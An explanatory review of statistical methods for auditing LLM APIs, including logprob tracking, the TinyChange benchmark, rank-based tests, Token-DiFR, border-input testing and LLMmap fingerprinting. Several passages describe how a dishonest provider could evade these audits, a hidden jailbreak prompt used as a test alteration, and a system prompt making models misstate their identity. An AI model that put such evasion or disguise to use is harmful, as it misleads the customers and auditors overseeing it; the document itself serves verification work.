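The filling rule can make $S$ understate a change, because a token that drops off the list may have become far less probable than the cutoff. But a busier server on the second date could shift the averages slightly even if the model hasn't changed.

### Why one token can be enough

One letter of input and one token of output may be enough to reveal even that a provider has fine-tuned a model on legal documents, because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter all of a model's weights, and the first token depends on weights throughout the model. Chauvin and colleagues point to earlier research in which fine-tuning on one subject changed answers on others.

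They also tested whether longer prompts would help, using 16 prompts of between 1.5 and 33 tokens, averaged across the models' tokenizers. The longest had an ROC AUC only about one percentage point higher than the shortest. They used the prompt "x" from then on.

Some changes don't affect the first token. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop once it has started writing. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare.

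### TinyChange

A test that detects a swap to a different model may still miss a slight fine-tune, and comparing tests only on large changes won't show which ones miss small changes. Chauvin and colleagues therefore built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model in steps that double in size.

| Alteration | Range | Versions per model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 1 to 512 steps, each on one conversation | 10 |
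| LoRA fine-tuning | 1 to 512 steps, each on one conversation | 10 |
| Pruning (removing weights, either the smallest or a random selection) | 0.1% to 100% of weights | 22 |
| Random noise added to every weight | Standard deviation from $2^{-15}$ to 1 | 16 |

They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Phi, Llama and OLMo families, which gave 290 altered versions. The fine-tuning examples were real conversations with GPT-4. Such models already write similarly, so the training changes them little and is hard to detect.

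Chauvin and colleagues ran 1,000 tests of each original model against itself and 1,000 against each altered version, then computed the ROC AUC from the two sets of scores. Each test used ten outputs per prompt from each side of the comparison. They mixed the logprob requests with random traffic to imitate a busy server.

| Method | Output tokens per test | ROC AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 20 | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) |
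| 100 multiple-choice questions | 9,900 | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) |
| Hamming MMD test | 20,000 | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) |

The first two intervals overlap, so the overall figures are weak evidence that logprob tracking is more accurate than the 100 abstract algebra questions. Its clearer advantage is that it needs about one five-hundredth of the output, which cuts the yearly cost of hourly tests from hundreds of dollars to cents. The questions may have done well because the test compares accuracy question by question. If a model gains one correct answer and loses another, its total score stays the same, but the test still counts both differences.

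The Hamming test scored 0.670 on TinyChange, which is low for a method that had a median power of 77.4% in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Those experiments used quantized and watermarked models, while many TinyChange versions differ from the original model by only a few small updates. At temperature 1, the randomness of the answers easily hides such small differences.

Logprob tracking was best at detecting the smallest alterations. If an AUC of 0.9 counts as reliable detection, the Hamming test reliably detected pruning only when it removed at least half the weights, and the question-based test only when it removed at least one-sixteenth. Logprob tracking reliably detected pruning of 1/1,024 of the weights, the smallest share in the benchmark. It also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

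In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues extended TinyChange to nine models and to even smaller alterations. They also tuned the two text-based methods and tried them at temperature 0, but logprob tracking remained the most accurate.

### Why LoRA is hard to detect

All three methods performed poorly on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices that the model adds to them. Chauvin and colleagues measured how much each kind of training changed the weights of the smallest Qwen model.

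| Steps | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.3 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 16 | $9.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 256 | $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{-3}$ |

It took 256 LoRA steps to move the weights about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. The proposed explanation is that LoRA can reproduce only part of a full update. Any matrix of weight changes is a sum of simple components with sizes $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, and its overall size is $\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$. LoRA of rank $k$ (8 in TinyChange) can reproduce at most $k$ components, so even its best approximation has a smaller size, $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}$. The argument assumes that LoRA training comes close to this best approximation.

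The difficulty comes from the small size of the update, and LoRA updates can be larger. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times higher and a rank of 64, and their test responded during the first pass through 500 examples, or about 16 training steps. A provider who uses LoRA to change a model's behavior noticeably will probably make a change closer in size to theirs than to TinyChange's smallest.

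### Fewer flagship models return logprobs

In the 2025 count, 23% of OpenRouter endpoints returned logprobs, including those for every available xAI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models. Fireworks AI and Azure returned five logprobs per token, xAI returned eight and the other providers returned 20. This was enough for Chauvin and colleagues to monitor 189 endpoints hourly.

Access to logprobs from the leading closed models has narrowed since. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of models that grade other models' answers, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned logprobs but Gemini 3.1 Pro does not. Anthropic's Claude has never returned them. Of the three families, Hsiao could therefore compare methods that need logprobs only on OpenAI's GPT models, up to GPT-5.4. OpenAI doesn't offer logprobs for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Hsiao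 looked mainly at flagship models, so the share of all endpoints that return logprobs could now be above or below 23%.

Providers can also make the method more expensive without removing logprobs. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

### Ranking an answer among reference answers

When an API returns only text but the model's weights are public, the auditor can get token probabilities from a trusted copy. In the rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues, the auditor sends each prompt once to the endpoint and 100 times to the trusted copy, then checks where the endpoint's answer ranks among the copy's 100 answers.

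To rank answers, the auditor must turn each into a number. The auditor runs the answer through the trusted copy and, at each position, sorts all the tokens in the vocabulary from most to least probable. The score is the average natural logarithm of the places that the answer's tokens take in these lists. An answer whose three tokens were in 1st, 1st and 3rd place scores $(0 + 0 + 1.10)/3 \approx 0.37$, and a higher score means a less predictable answer. Zhu and colleagues compared this score with four others, including the log-probability of the answer, and found that this score best separated original models from altered ones.

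If the endpoint serves the same model, its answer is one more draw from the distribution that produced the 100 reference answers, so it is equally likely to take any of the 101 possible ranks. Expressed as a fraction from 0 to 1, the rank is uniform and falls in each tenth of the range about 10% of the time. This is true for every prompt, however predictable or varied the answers are, so the auditor can pool ranks from very different prompts.

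Ties need care, because short answers often have identical scores. The rank of the endpoint's answer to prompt $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{B_i + U_i E_i}{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of reference answers, $B_i$ is how many of them score lower, $E_i$ is how many have exactly the same score, and $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the endpoint gives an answer that ties with 50 of the 100 reference answers and beats none, its rank is a random value between 0 and 0.5. Without this step, ranks would pile up at a few values even if nothing had changed.

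A quantized model may choose improbable tokens slightly more often, which pushes ranks toward 1. A lower temperature pushes them toward 0. The auditor measures the departure from uniformity with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Here $r_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest of the ranks from $n$ prompts, and $(k - 0.5)/n$ is the value it would have if the ranks were evenly spaced. The test raises an alarm if $\omega^2$ exceeds a threshold that it would exceed 5% of the time if the ranks were uniform.

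Uniform ranks don't prove that the two distributions are equal. They would if every answer had a different score, but an answer whose tokens are in 1st and 2nd place scores the same as one whose tokens are in 2nd and 1st. A change that only swaps the probabilities of two such answers leaves the ranks uniform.

The table uses the same score as the earlier comparison with the Hamming test. Random alarms would score 0.05. The ranges cover three models for quantization and two models for the hidden prompts, which told the model to ignore its safety rules.

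| Change | Rank-based test | Hamming test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.39–0.64 | 0.21–0.63 |
| 8-bit weights | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

Much of the rank-based test's power depends on comparing answers to the same prompt. Zhu and colleagues also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same scores, but pooled them across prompts before comparing the two versions of the model. On a 4-bit Gemma-2 9B, it scored 0.02, against 0.39 for the rank-based test. Scores probably differ far more between prompts than between the two versions, so pooling makes the smaller difference hard to detect.

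The rank-based test is also less sensitive to harmless differences. When Zhu and colleagues moved an unchanged model to another type of GPU, the rank-based test raised an alarm in 6% to 9% of trials, compared with 8% to 14% for the Hamming test. On the Hugging Face service whose missing spaces set off the Hamming test every time, the rank-based test raised an alarm in only 19% of trials, because a missing space has much less effect on how probable the later words are.

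### Replaying the random choices

The rank-based test has to allow for every answer the model could have drawn. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, rule out most of these answers with a method called Token-DiFR, short for token divergence from reference. A computer generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. If the auditor chooses the seed and knows how the provider uses it, the auditor can repeat the provider's random draws and work out which token the model should have produced.

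Many servers, including those that run vLLM, choose tokens with the Gumbel-Max trick. They add a random number $g_i$ to the logit $\ell_i$ of each token, scaled by the temperature $T$, and pick the token with the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

If the random numbers come from a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, each token wins with exactly its softmax probability. The auditor computes the same totals on the trusted copy, finds the winner $\hat{t}$, and scores the token $t^*$ that the provider returned:

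$$\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}$$

Suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the random numbers are 0.25, 1.30 and −0.40. Adding each random number to its logit gives 2.25, 2.30 and −0.40, so the provider should return the second token. The score is the gap between the highest total and the total of the token actually returned. It is 0 for the second token and 0.05 for the first, a gap that rounding could explain. The third token would score 2.70, which would require a much larger error.

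The auditor runs the prompt and the provider's whole answer through the trusted copy in one pass, without generating the answer again. The trusted copy scores each token given the provider's own text up to that point, so one harmless mismatch doesn't make later tokens count as mismatches, the way it does when an auditor compares two separately generated answers.

With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens match exactly when the provider is honest. But often more than 95% still match when the model is slightly misconfigured. The auditor therefore has to average scores over many tokens, capping them so that a few extreme scores don't dominate. On Llama 3.1 8B, the 99th percentile of the scores was 0.00 for every honest setup and 1.04 for 4-bit weights.

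Karvonen and colleagues set the alarm threshold by running the correct model on several kinds of hardware and measuring how much the scores varied. The table shows the ROC AUC for their hardest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest runs on two GPU types pooled. The KV cache is the server's store of intermediate results for earlier tokens, and some providers keep it at 8 bits to save memory.

| Deviation | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
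|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The small temperature change is hard to detect here because the two GPU types already produce differences of about that size. When the auditor used the same GPU type and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

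Karvonen and colleagues also report that 8-bit weights, which the rank-based test mostly missed, can be detected from a few thousand tokens. The rank-based test used up to 3,000 tokens from the endpoint (100 answers of at most 30 tokens each), so the amount of text is probably not the main reason for the difference. The shared seed is a more likely reason, although the two papers used different models and measured success differently.

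The threshold also changes what counts as the same model. Gao and colleagues define sameness as equal distributions, but Token-DiFR tests whether an endpoint stays within the range of setups the auditor accepts. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the correct weights run through Hugging Face's software differed from the reference about as much as runs with an 8-bit KV cache did. Karvonen and colleagues decided this was too much to count as noise and left those Hugging Face runs out of their main baseline. They say the choice of range is ultimately up to the user.

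### What each test requires of the provider

Without a shared seed, the auditor can fall back on cross-entropy, the average negative logprob that the trusted copy gives to the returned tokens. Karvonen and colleagues found that detecting quantization this way took roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples. A dishonest provider can also defeat the test by lowering the temperature, which makes answers more probable under the original model and can offset the slight drop in probability that quantization tends to cause. When the researchers ran a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 0.89 instead of 1, the two effects canceled out and cross-entropy did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the change. They argue that the Hamming and rank-based tests are open to similar manipulation, but their experiment covers only cross-entropy.

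At temperature 0 there are no random draws to replay, so Token-DiFR needs no seed. The auditor checks whether each token had the highest logit. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public Llama providers this way. But a provider could pass this check by serving the real model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at other temperatures.

| | Logprob tracking | Rank-based test | Token-DiFR |
|---|---|---|---|
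| API must return | Logprobs of the first token | Text | Text generated from the auditor's seed |
| Provider must disclose | Nothing more | Sampling settings | Sampling settings and method |
| Auditor must run | No model | Trusted copy, 100 answers per prompt | Trusted copy, one pass per answer |
| Works on closed models | Yes | No | No |

The rank-based test requires the least from the API of the three. It also works on ordinary user questions, which a cheating provider would struggle to pick out from other traffic. Repeated requests for one token after "x" are much easier to recognize.

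Token-DiFR needs the most cooperation. vLLM lets users set a seed for each request, and its sampling code is public, but a provider with its own sampling code would have to share it. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested the method with speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. Their other method, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, but the provider must send compressed copies of the model's internal states with each answer.

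Logprob tracking compares an endpoint with its own past, so it tests stability rather than identity. An auditor could use a trusted copy as the reference instead, but the method is so sensitive that a different GPU or software version might trigger a false alarm. Of the three methods, only logprob tracking works on closed models, and only on those that return logprobs.

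## Can one-word answers reveal a change?

Most endpoints don't return logprobs, and an auditor who sees only text learns very little from one token under ordinary sampling. Chauvin and colleagues therefore looked for prompts on which a single visible token gives nearly as much information as a list of logprobs. Their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost exactly tied for most probable. Earlier methods such as ESF and TRAP needed a model's weights to find sensitive prompts, while B3IT finds them by sending queries.

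### A tie at low temperature

For most prompts, one token is clearly the most likely. At a temperature near 0, the endpoint starts its answer with that token every time, even after a small change to the weights. If two tokens are tied for most likely, the endpoint sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights puts one of them ahead, and the endpoint stops returning the other.

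Under the softmax formula, if two tokens' logits differ by $\Delta$, the leading one has probability $1/(1 + e^{-\Delta/T})$. The table gives this probability before and after an update that widens the gap by 0.01.

| Temperature | Tied prompt (gap 0, then 0.01) | Prompt with a clear leader (gap 1, then 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, then 50.25% | 73.1%, then 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50%, then 52.5% | 99.995%, then 99.996% |
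| 0.01 | 50%, then 73.1% | 100% both times |
| 0.001 | 50%, then 99.995% | 100% both times |

An auditor using the tied prompt would need about 630,000 answers from each version to detect this update at temperature 1, but only 66 at temperature 0.01, according to the standard formula for comparing two proportions. At 0.001, a few answers are enough because the new version almost never returns the second token.

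### The signal-to-noise ratio

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They consider only the first token and assume that separate requests give independent draws. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights. The changed model has weights $\theta + \epsilon h$, where the direction $h$ determines which weights move and in what proportion, and $\epsilon$ determines how far. If the change is small, the token probabilities shift by about $\epsilon J h$. The Jacobian matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each token's probability changes with each weight.

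With enough samples, an auditor can detect any fixed change almost surely, so a useful theory has to make the change smaller as the sample grows. Chauvin and colleagues set $\epsilon = s/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ draws, with $s$ constant. For large $n$, the best possible test with false-alarm rate $\alpha$ then misses the change with probability

$$\Phi\big(Q_\alpha - |s|\,\text{SNR}(h)\big), \qquad \text{SNR}^2(h) = (Jh)^T F^{-1} (Jh)$$

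Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $Q_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$, which is 1.645 for 5%. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, where the signal is $Jh$, the shift in the probabilities, and the noise is $F$, the covariance matrix of a single draw. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the test misses the change 95% of the time if $|s|\,\text{SNR}$ is 0, which is no better than raising alarms at random. It misses 74% of the time at 1, about 20% at 2.5, and about 1% at 4. These rates are for the best test, which requires knowing both distributions in advance. An auditor has to estimate them and will do somewhat worse.

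The auditor has no influence over $h$ and can't compute $J$ without the weights, but does choose the prompt and the temperature. For a prompt with only two plausible tokens, the ratio simplifies to

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{g^2\,p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the leading token and $g$ is the rate at which the update changes the gap between the two logits. Lowering the temperature has two opposite effects. It makes $1/T^2$ larger, but if one token leads, it also pushes $p$ toward 1 and so makes $p(1-p)$ smaller. For a gap of $\Delta$, the product $p(1-p)$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-\Delta/T}$, which eventually outpaces the growth of $1/T^2$. On a tied prompt, $p(1-p)$ is 1/4 at every temperature, so nothing offsets the growth. With $g = 1$, the squared ratios are:

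| Temperature | Tied prompt | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | about $4 \times 10^{-40}$ |

As the temperature approaches 0, the ratio goes to 0 if the prompt has one top token and to infinity if it has two or more. Chauvin and colleagues call this a phase transition. It happens whatever the weights are, so the auditor doesn't need to know them.

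The theorem's only condition is that the update must not move all the tied logits by the same amount, because that would preserve the tie. Chauvin and colleagues show that an update in a random direction meets this condition with probability one. Real updates aren't random, but one would preserve several ties at once only by an unlikely coincidence or if the provider designed it to.

### Why ties occur

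Chauvin and colleagues found many pairs of exactly equal logits, although in theory a logit can be any real number and the probability of a tie is zero. They attribute the ties to the limited precision of computer arithmetic and to the nondeterminism of servers.

Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so logits of 20.03 and 19.97 both become 20. Software that breaks such ties by a fixed rule still returns the same token every time, unless the server's batches change and the rounding errors change with them.

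Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, separated the two effects on a small Qwen model running in bfloat16 at temperature 0. When they repeated the same computation, none of 60 outputs changed. When they processed the prompts in batches of four, 104 of 150 outputs changed within 128 tokens. They also tried padding the prompts and checking several guessed tokens in one pass. Across the three variations, 296 outputs diverged from the original, and the top two logits had always been within 0.375 of each other at the first token that differed. Only 10.9% of all positions had a gap that small.

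How much a model's output varies depends heavily on the number format. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran sequences through another small Qwen model, first alone and then in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 next-token choices, batching changed 320 in bfloat16, 45 in float16 (which has three more binary digits of precision), and none in a 32-bit format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also reports almost no variation at 32 bits.

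Border inputs therefore depend on the server as well as the model. A server with batch-invariant routines should have none at temperature 0, but an auditor of such a server could compare two answers instead.

Rounding noise also limits how sensitive the method can be. The theorem is about exact ties as the temperature approaches zero, but the rounding noise on a real server doesn't vanish with the temperature. In the bfloat16 runs of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, batching typically moved the gap between the top two logits by about 0.08. An update that moves the gap by much less than that will change how often each token appears, but both will still appear.

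### Finding border inputs

The search needs no knowledge of the model. Its candidates are prompts of a single token, because short prompts are cheap. Chauvin and colleagues collected them from 11 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, which together cover 47 models. For models whose tokenizer is secret, such as Claude, they started with the strings that most of the 11 treat as one token. The auditor then follows these steps:

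1. Send a candidate three times at the lowest temperature the API allows, and record the first token of each answer.
2. Keep the candidate if the three tokens are not all the same.
3. Stop after finding enough border inputs, normally five.
4. Send each border input 50 more times and store the answers as the reference.

Making up to three requests per candidate is a compromise between missing ties and using requests on candidates that have none. An even tie gives the same token twice in a row half the time, so two requests miss half of these ties, three miss a quarter and four miss an eighth. If 1% of candidates are even ties and the auditor stops as soon as two answers differ, finding one takes an average of 400 requests with a limit of two per candidate, 399 with three and 456 with four. Three is the best limit unless more than 75% of candidates are ties, but its advantage over two is negligible.

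This calculation assumes that the two tokens are equally likely, but many near-ties are lopsided. The Feynman answers from Thinking Machines Lab split 992 to 8, and three draws from that split would include both answers only 2.4% of the time. The search is more likely to find even ties, which are also the most useful.

### Comparing the tokens

To check for a change, the auditor sends each border input three more times. In the simplest version of the test, the auditor compares the tokens seen now with those in the reference and raises an alarm if any token appears in only one of the two sets.

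Suppose $k$ tokens are tied and equally likely, and the auditor has $n_1$ reference draws and $n_2$ new ones. If nothing has changed, a false alarm can occur only if some tied token fails to show up in one of the two samples. A given token is missing from $n$ draws with probability $(1 - 1/k)^n$. Adding this up over all $k$ tokens and both samples gives an upper bound:

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \leq k\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n_1} + k\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n_2}$$

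With two tied tokens, 50 reference draws and 3 new draws, the first term is practically zero and the second is $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 0.25$. An unchanged endpoint therefore gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, and the auditor can't tell this apart from a broken tie. Ten new draws would lower that rate to 0.2%. With three tied tokens, three new draws miss at least one of them 78% of the time.

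Misses are much rarer. If the change leaves some tokens in common between the old and new ties, let $p_1$ be the share of the old tied tokens that are still tied for the top and $p_2$ the share of the new ones that were tied before. The test stays silent only if every draw on both sides happens to be one of the shared tokens, so

$$P(\text{miss}) \leq p_1^{n_1}\,p_2^{n_2}$$

A two-way tie usually collapses to one of its two tokens, in which case $p_1 = 1/2$ and $p_2 = 1$. With 50 reference draws, the probability of a miss is then $(1/2)^{50}$, less than one in a quadrillion.

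No other test could do much better on a two-way tie. Chauvin and colleagues show that with $n$ draws on each side, the false-alarm and miss probabilities of any test add up to at least $2^{-(n+1)}$. When comparing the lists, the upper bounds on these two probabilities add up to $5 \times 2^{-n}$, ten times that minimum. Three or four extra draws on each side make up the difference.

### Averaging over five prompts

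The simplest version raises an alarm if any one prompt shows a mismatch. With five evenly tied prompts and three new draws each, it would raise a false alarm $1 - 0.75^5 = 76\%$ of the time. In their experiments Chauvin and colleagues instead measured how far apart the old and new answers were on each prompt and averaged the result over the prompts. They used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability over all tokens:

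$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |P(i) - Q(i)|$$

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no token in common. Suppose the reference for a prompt is 25 "Yes" answers and 25 "No" answers. If the three new answers are two "Yes" and one "No", or the reverse, the distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(|0.5 - 0.667| + |0.5 - 0.333|) = 0.17$. If all three are "Yes" or all three are "No", it is 0.5. If all three are "Maybe", it is 1.

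If five such prompts each still return only their two original tokens, the average distance depends only on how many prompts gave the same token three times. The table shows the results at different alarm thresholds when nothing has changed and when an update has broken three of the five ties.

| Alarm if this many prompts give one token | Average distance | False alarms | Detection, three ties broken |
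|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.23 | 76% | 100% |
| 2 or more | 0.30 | 37% | 100% |
| 3 or more | 0.37 | 10% | 100% |
| 4 or more | 0.43 | 1.6% | 44% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 6% |

An auditor who wants few false alarms from only 15 requests can therefore count on detecting only updates that break nearly every tie. Extra draws help detect the others.

Lopsided prompts can even mislead the test. If the reference is 90% "Yes" and 10% "No" and an update removes "No" altogether, three new answers will all be "Yes", at a distance of 0.1 from the reference. That is the smallest distance three answers can give, and the unchanged endpoint would give it 73% of the time. If the update removes "Yes" instead, the distance is 0.9, and the change is obvious.

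Spreading the requests over several prompts protects against this, since the auditor doesn't know which ties are even or which ones an update will break. In the experiments, five prompts with ten draws each did better than one prompt with 50. Chauvin and colleagues chose five prompts with three draws each to balance accuracy and cost.

### Results on TinyChange

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on the extended TinyChange benchmark, whose smallest changes include pruning about one weight in a million. They tried 20,000 single-token prompts on each of the nine models and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model, or 0.5% to 6% of the prompts. OLMo began every answer with the same token, so for that model they generated two tokens and used the second.

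With 15 requests per test, B3IT had an ROC AUC of 0.9, averaged over all models and alterations. The next-best black-box method, the Hamming test of Gao and colleagues run at temperature 0, scored 0.61 on the same budget and needed about 30 times that budget to reach 0.88. All the methods had 50 reference answers per prompt. Logprob tracking was somewhat more accurate than B3IT.

B3IT scored 0.87 on models fine-tuned for a single step on one conversation. That is high for such a small change and so few one-token answers, but the method isn't reliable enough for a single test to be conclusive.

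If every alteration had broken five even ties, the AUC would have been above 0.99, so either many of the smallest alterations left some ties unbroken or many of the ties were uneven to begin with.

### How common border inputs are

Chauvin and colleagues ran the benchmark on their own machines, with simulated traffic. To see whether the method would work in practice, they looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints that serve 78 models from 34 providers. They chose mostly cheap endpoints from OpenRouter, so the most expensive models are missing. The table shows the share of endpoints where they found at least one border input, and the share where they found the five that the method normally uses.

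| Search | At least one | At least five |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts | 73% | 66% |
| 2,000 prompts | 76% | 69% |
| 2,000 prompts, including endpoints that always reason | 78% | 69% |

Doubling the number of prompts revealed ties on only four more endpoints, so an endpoint that shows none early will probably show none later. On most endpoints the search took fewer than 1,500 requests per border input.

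The number of border inputs found for a model can depend on which provider serves it. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 6,000 requests to DeepSeek's own endpoint found none, but a shorter search found more than 100 on DeepInfra, which serves the model with 4-bit weights. An earlier search for Claude Sonnet 4.5 found dozens on Anthropic's API but none on Amazon Bedrock after nearly 15,000 requests. Differences in how the servers batch requests and round numbers could explain this, though Chauvin and colleagues didn't test it. The Claude result also shows that B3IT can be used on models that have never returned logprobs.

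An auditor can't assume that one endpoint's border inputs will also be border inputs on another. If a prompt was a border input on one endpoint, the odds that it was one on a second endpoint were 2.4 times higher when two providers served the same model, but only 1.07 times higher when the models differed. Chauvin and colleagues expected this, because a tie that a single training step can break is unlikely to also occur in a different model.

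The same fragility forces the auditor to start over after each detected change. Once a prompt's tie has collapsed to one token, the prompt is no longer a border input and won't reveal the next small update. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), which describes a monitor that sends the same fixed prompts to every endpoint, identifies the need to start over as a key difference between the two approaches.

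Like logprob tracking, B3IT tests whether the model behind an endpoint has changed, not which model it is. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) notes this limit, and *KBF* (2026), a study of services that resell access to other companies' models, left B3IT out of its comparison for this reason. Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight.

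### Hidden reasoning and temperature zero

B3IT needs the first token that the model generates. Many recent models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, so the first word of the final answer depends on all of that reasoning. Chauvin and colleagues therefore asked the API to turn reasoning off. If that failed, they allowed as little reasoning as the endpoint would accept and used the first word of the reasoning text. This added only three endpoints to the 99 where they had already found border inputs, and the extra tokens made each query more expensive.

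If the provider hides the reasoning, the auditor can't see the first token. This ruled out two Amazon Bedrock endpoints that serve OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. In the published paper, Chauvin and colleagues say that border inputs are easy to find on most of the endpoints they tested, but in their abstract on the ICML website they make the claim only for endpoints without reasoning. The auditor must also be able to set the temperature, which OpenAI doesn't allow for GPT-6 Astra.

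Temperature 0 is another difficulty, because many endpoints behaved differently at exactly 0 than their behavior at very low temperatures would suggest. Chauvin and colleagues suspect that providers have written separate code for this setting. They cite Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which reports that in December 2024 the company found that its software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Some steps of the calculation ran at 16 bits and others at 32, so they could give different results for which token was most probable. Anthropic added a workaround for temperature 0, then removed it in August 2025 when it rewrote its sampling code. The removal exposed a second bug.

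An auditor who tests only at temperature 0 may therefore be testing code that most users' requests never reach. A fix to that code could set off an alarm even though nothing has changed for those users, and a sampling bug that affects only higher temperatures would go unnoticed.

A temperature slightly above 0 avoids the special case and finds more border inputs, but they are less sensitive. At a temperature of 0.1, the answers to a prompt whose top two logits differ by 0.1 split 73 to 27. Three draws will not all match 59% of the time, so the search often accepts the prompt as a border input. An update that widens the gap by 0.01 shifts the split only to 75 to 25, and the auditor again needs thousands of answers to detect it.

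## How can an unknown model be identified from its answers?

A test that identifies the model behind an endpoint should ignore small differences, so that it still identifies Llama 3.1 8B under a new system prompt or on another GPU. This is the opposite of a change detector such as B3IT, which should react to every small difference.

A fingerprint is a signature that sets one model apart from others. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes fingerprints, which come from a model's own parameters and behavior, from watermarks, which someone adds on purpose. A fingerprint therefore works even on models whose developers did not plan for it.

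Border inputs make poor fingerprints because the overlap Chauvin and colleagues found between endpoints serving the same model is too small. Suppose 2% of ordinary prompts are border inputs on one endpoint. Among prompts that are border inputs on another endpoint, that share would be only 4.7% if both endpoints serve the same model (odds ratio 2.40, 95% interval 2.12 to 2.72) and 2.1% if they serve different models (odds ratio 1.07). An auditor would need hundreds of known border inputs to tell 4.7% from 2.1%.

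### Asking a model for its name

The simplest test is to ask the endpoint what model it is. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 open models that gave a wrong answer. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. Only one of the 42 models tested, an early Mistral 7B, gave its exact version. Wrong answers usually come from training on text from OpenAI's models, which can teach a model to introduce itself as ChatGPT.

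A provider can also dictate the name a model gives. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo a system prompt saying that they were Claude, and both models then said they were. A model's stated name is weak evidence of whether the provider has swapped models, because one sentence in the prompt can disguise a swap and the genuine model may also give the wrong name.

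Asking a model which model it is can help identify it even when the answer is wrong, as long as the answer is consistent. Phi-3-mini outputs "GPT-4" while the larger Phi-3-medium outputs "Phi", so the question distinguishes two models from the same family.

### LLMmap's eight queries

Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap for security testers who want to know which model runs inside an application, because many attacks work better when tailored to one model. Customers of shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, also want to know which model they are using.

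Let $y_{v,s}(q)$ be the answer of model version $v$ to query $q$ in configuration $s$, which covers the system prompt, the sampling settings and any software around the model. Let $d$ be a distance between answers. A good query makes the first of these averages large and the second small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[d(y_{v,s}(q),\,y_{v',s}(q))\big] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[d(y_{v,s}(q),\,y_{v,s'}(q))\big]$$

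The first compares different models and the second compares one model with itself in different configurations.

The researchers didn't solve for such queries directly. They wrote some by hand, had ChatGPT produce more in the same vein, and ended up with a pool of about 50. A greedy search then picked one query at a time, always the one that most improved the accuracy of the classifier. It chose these eight:

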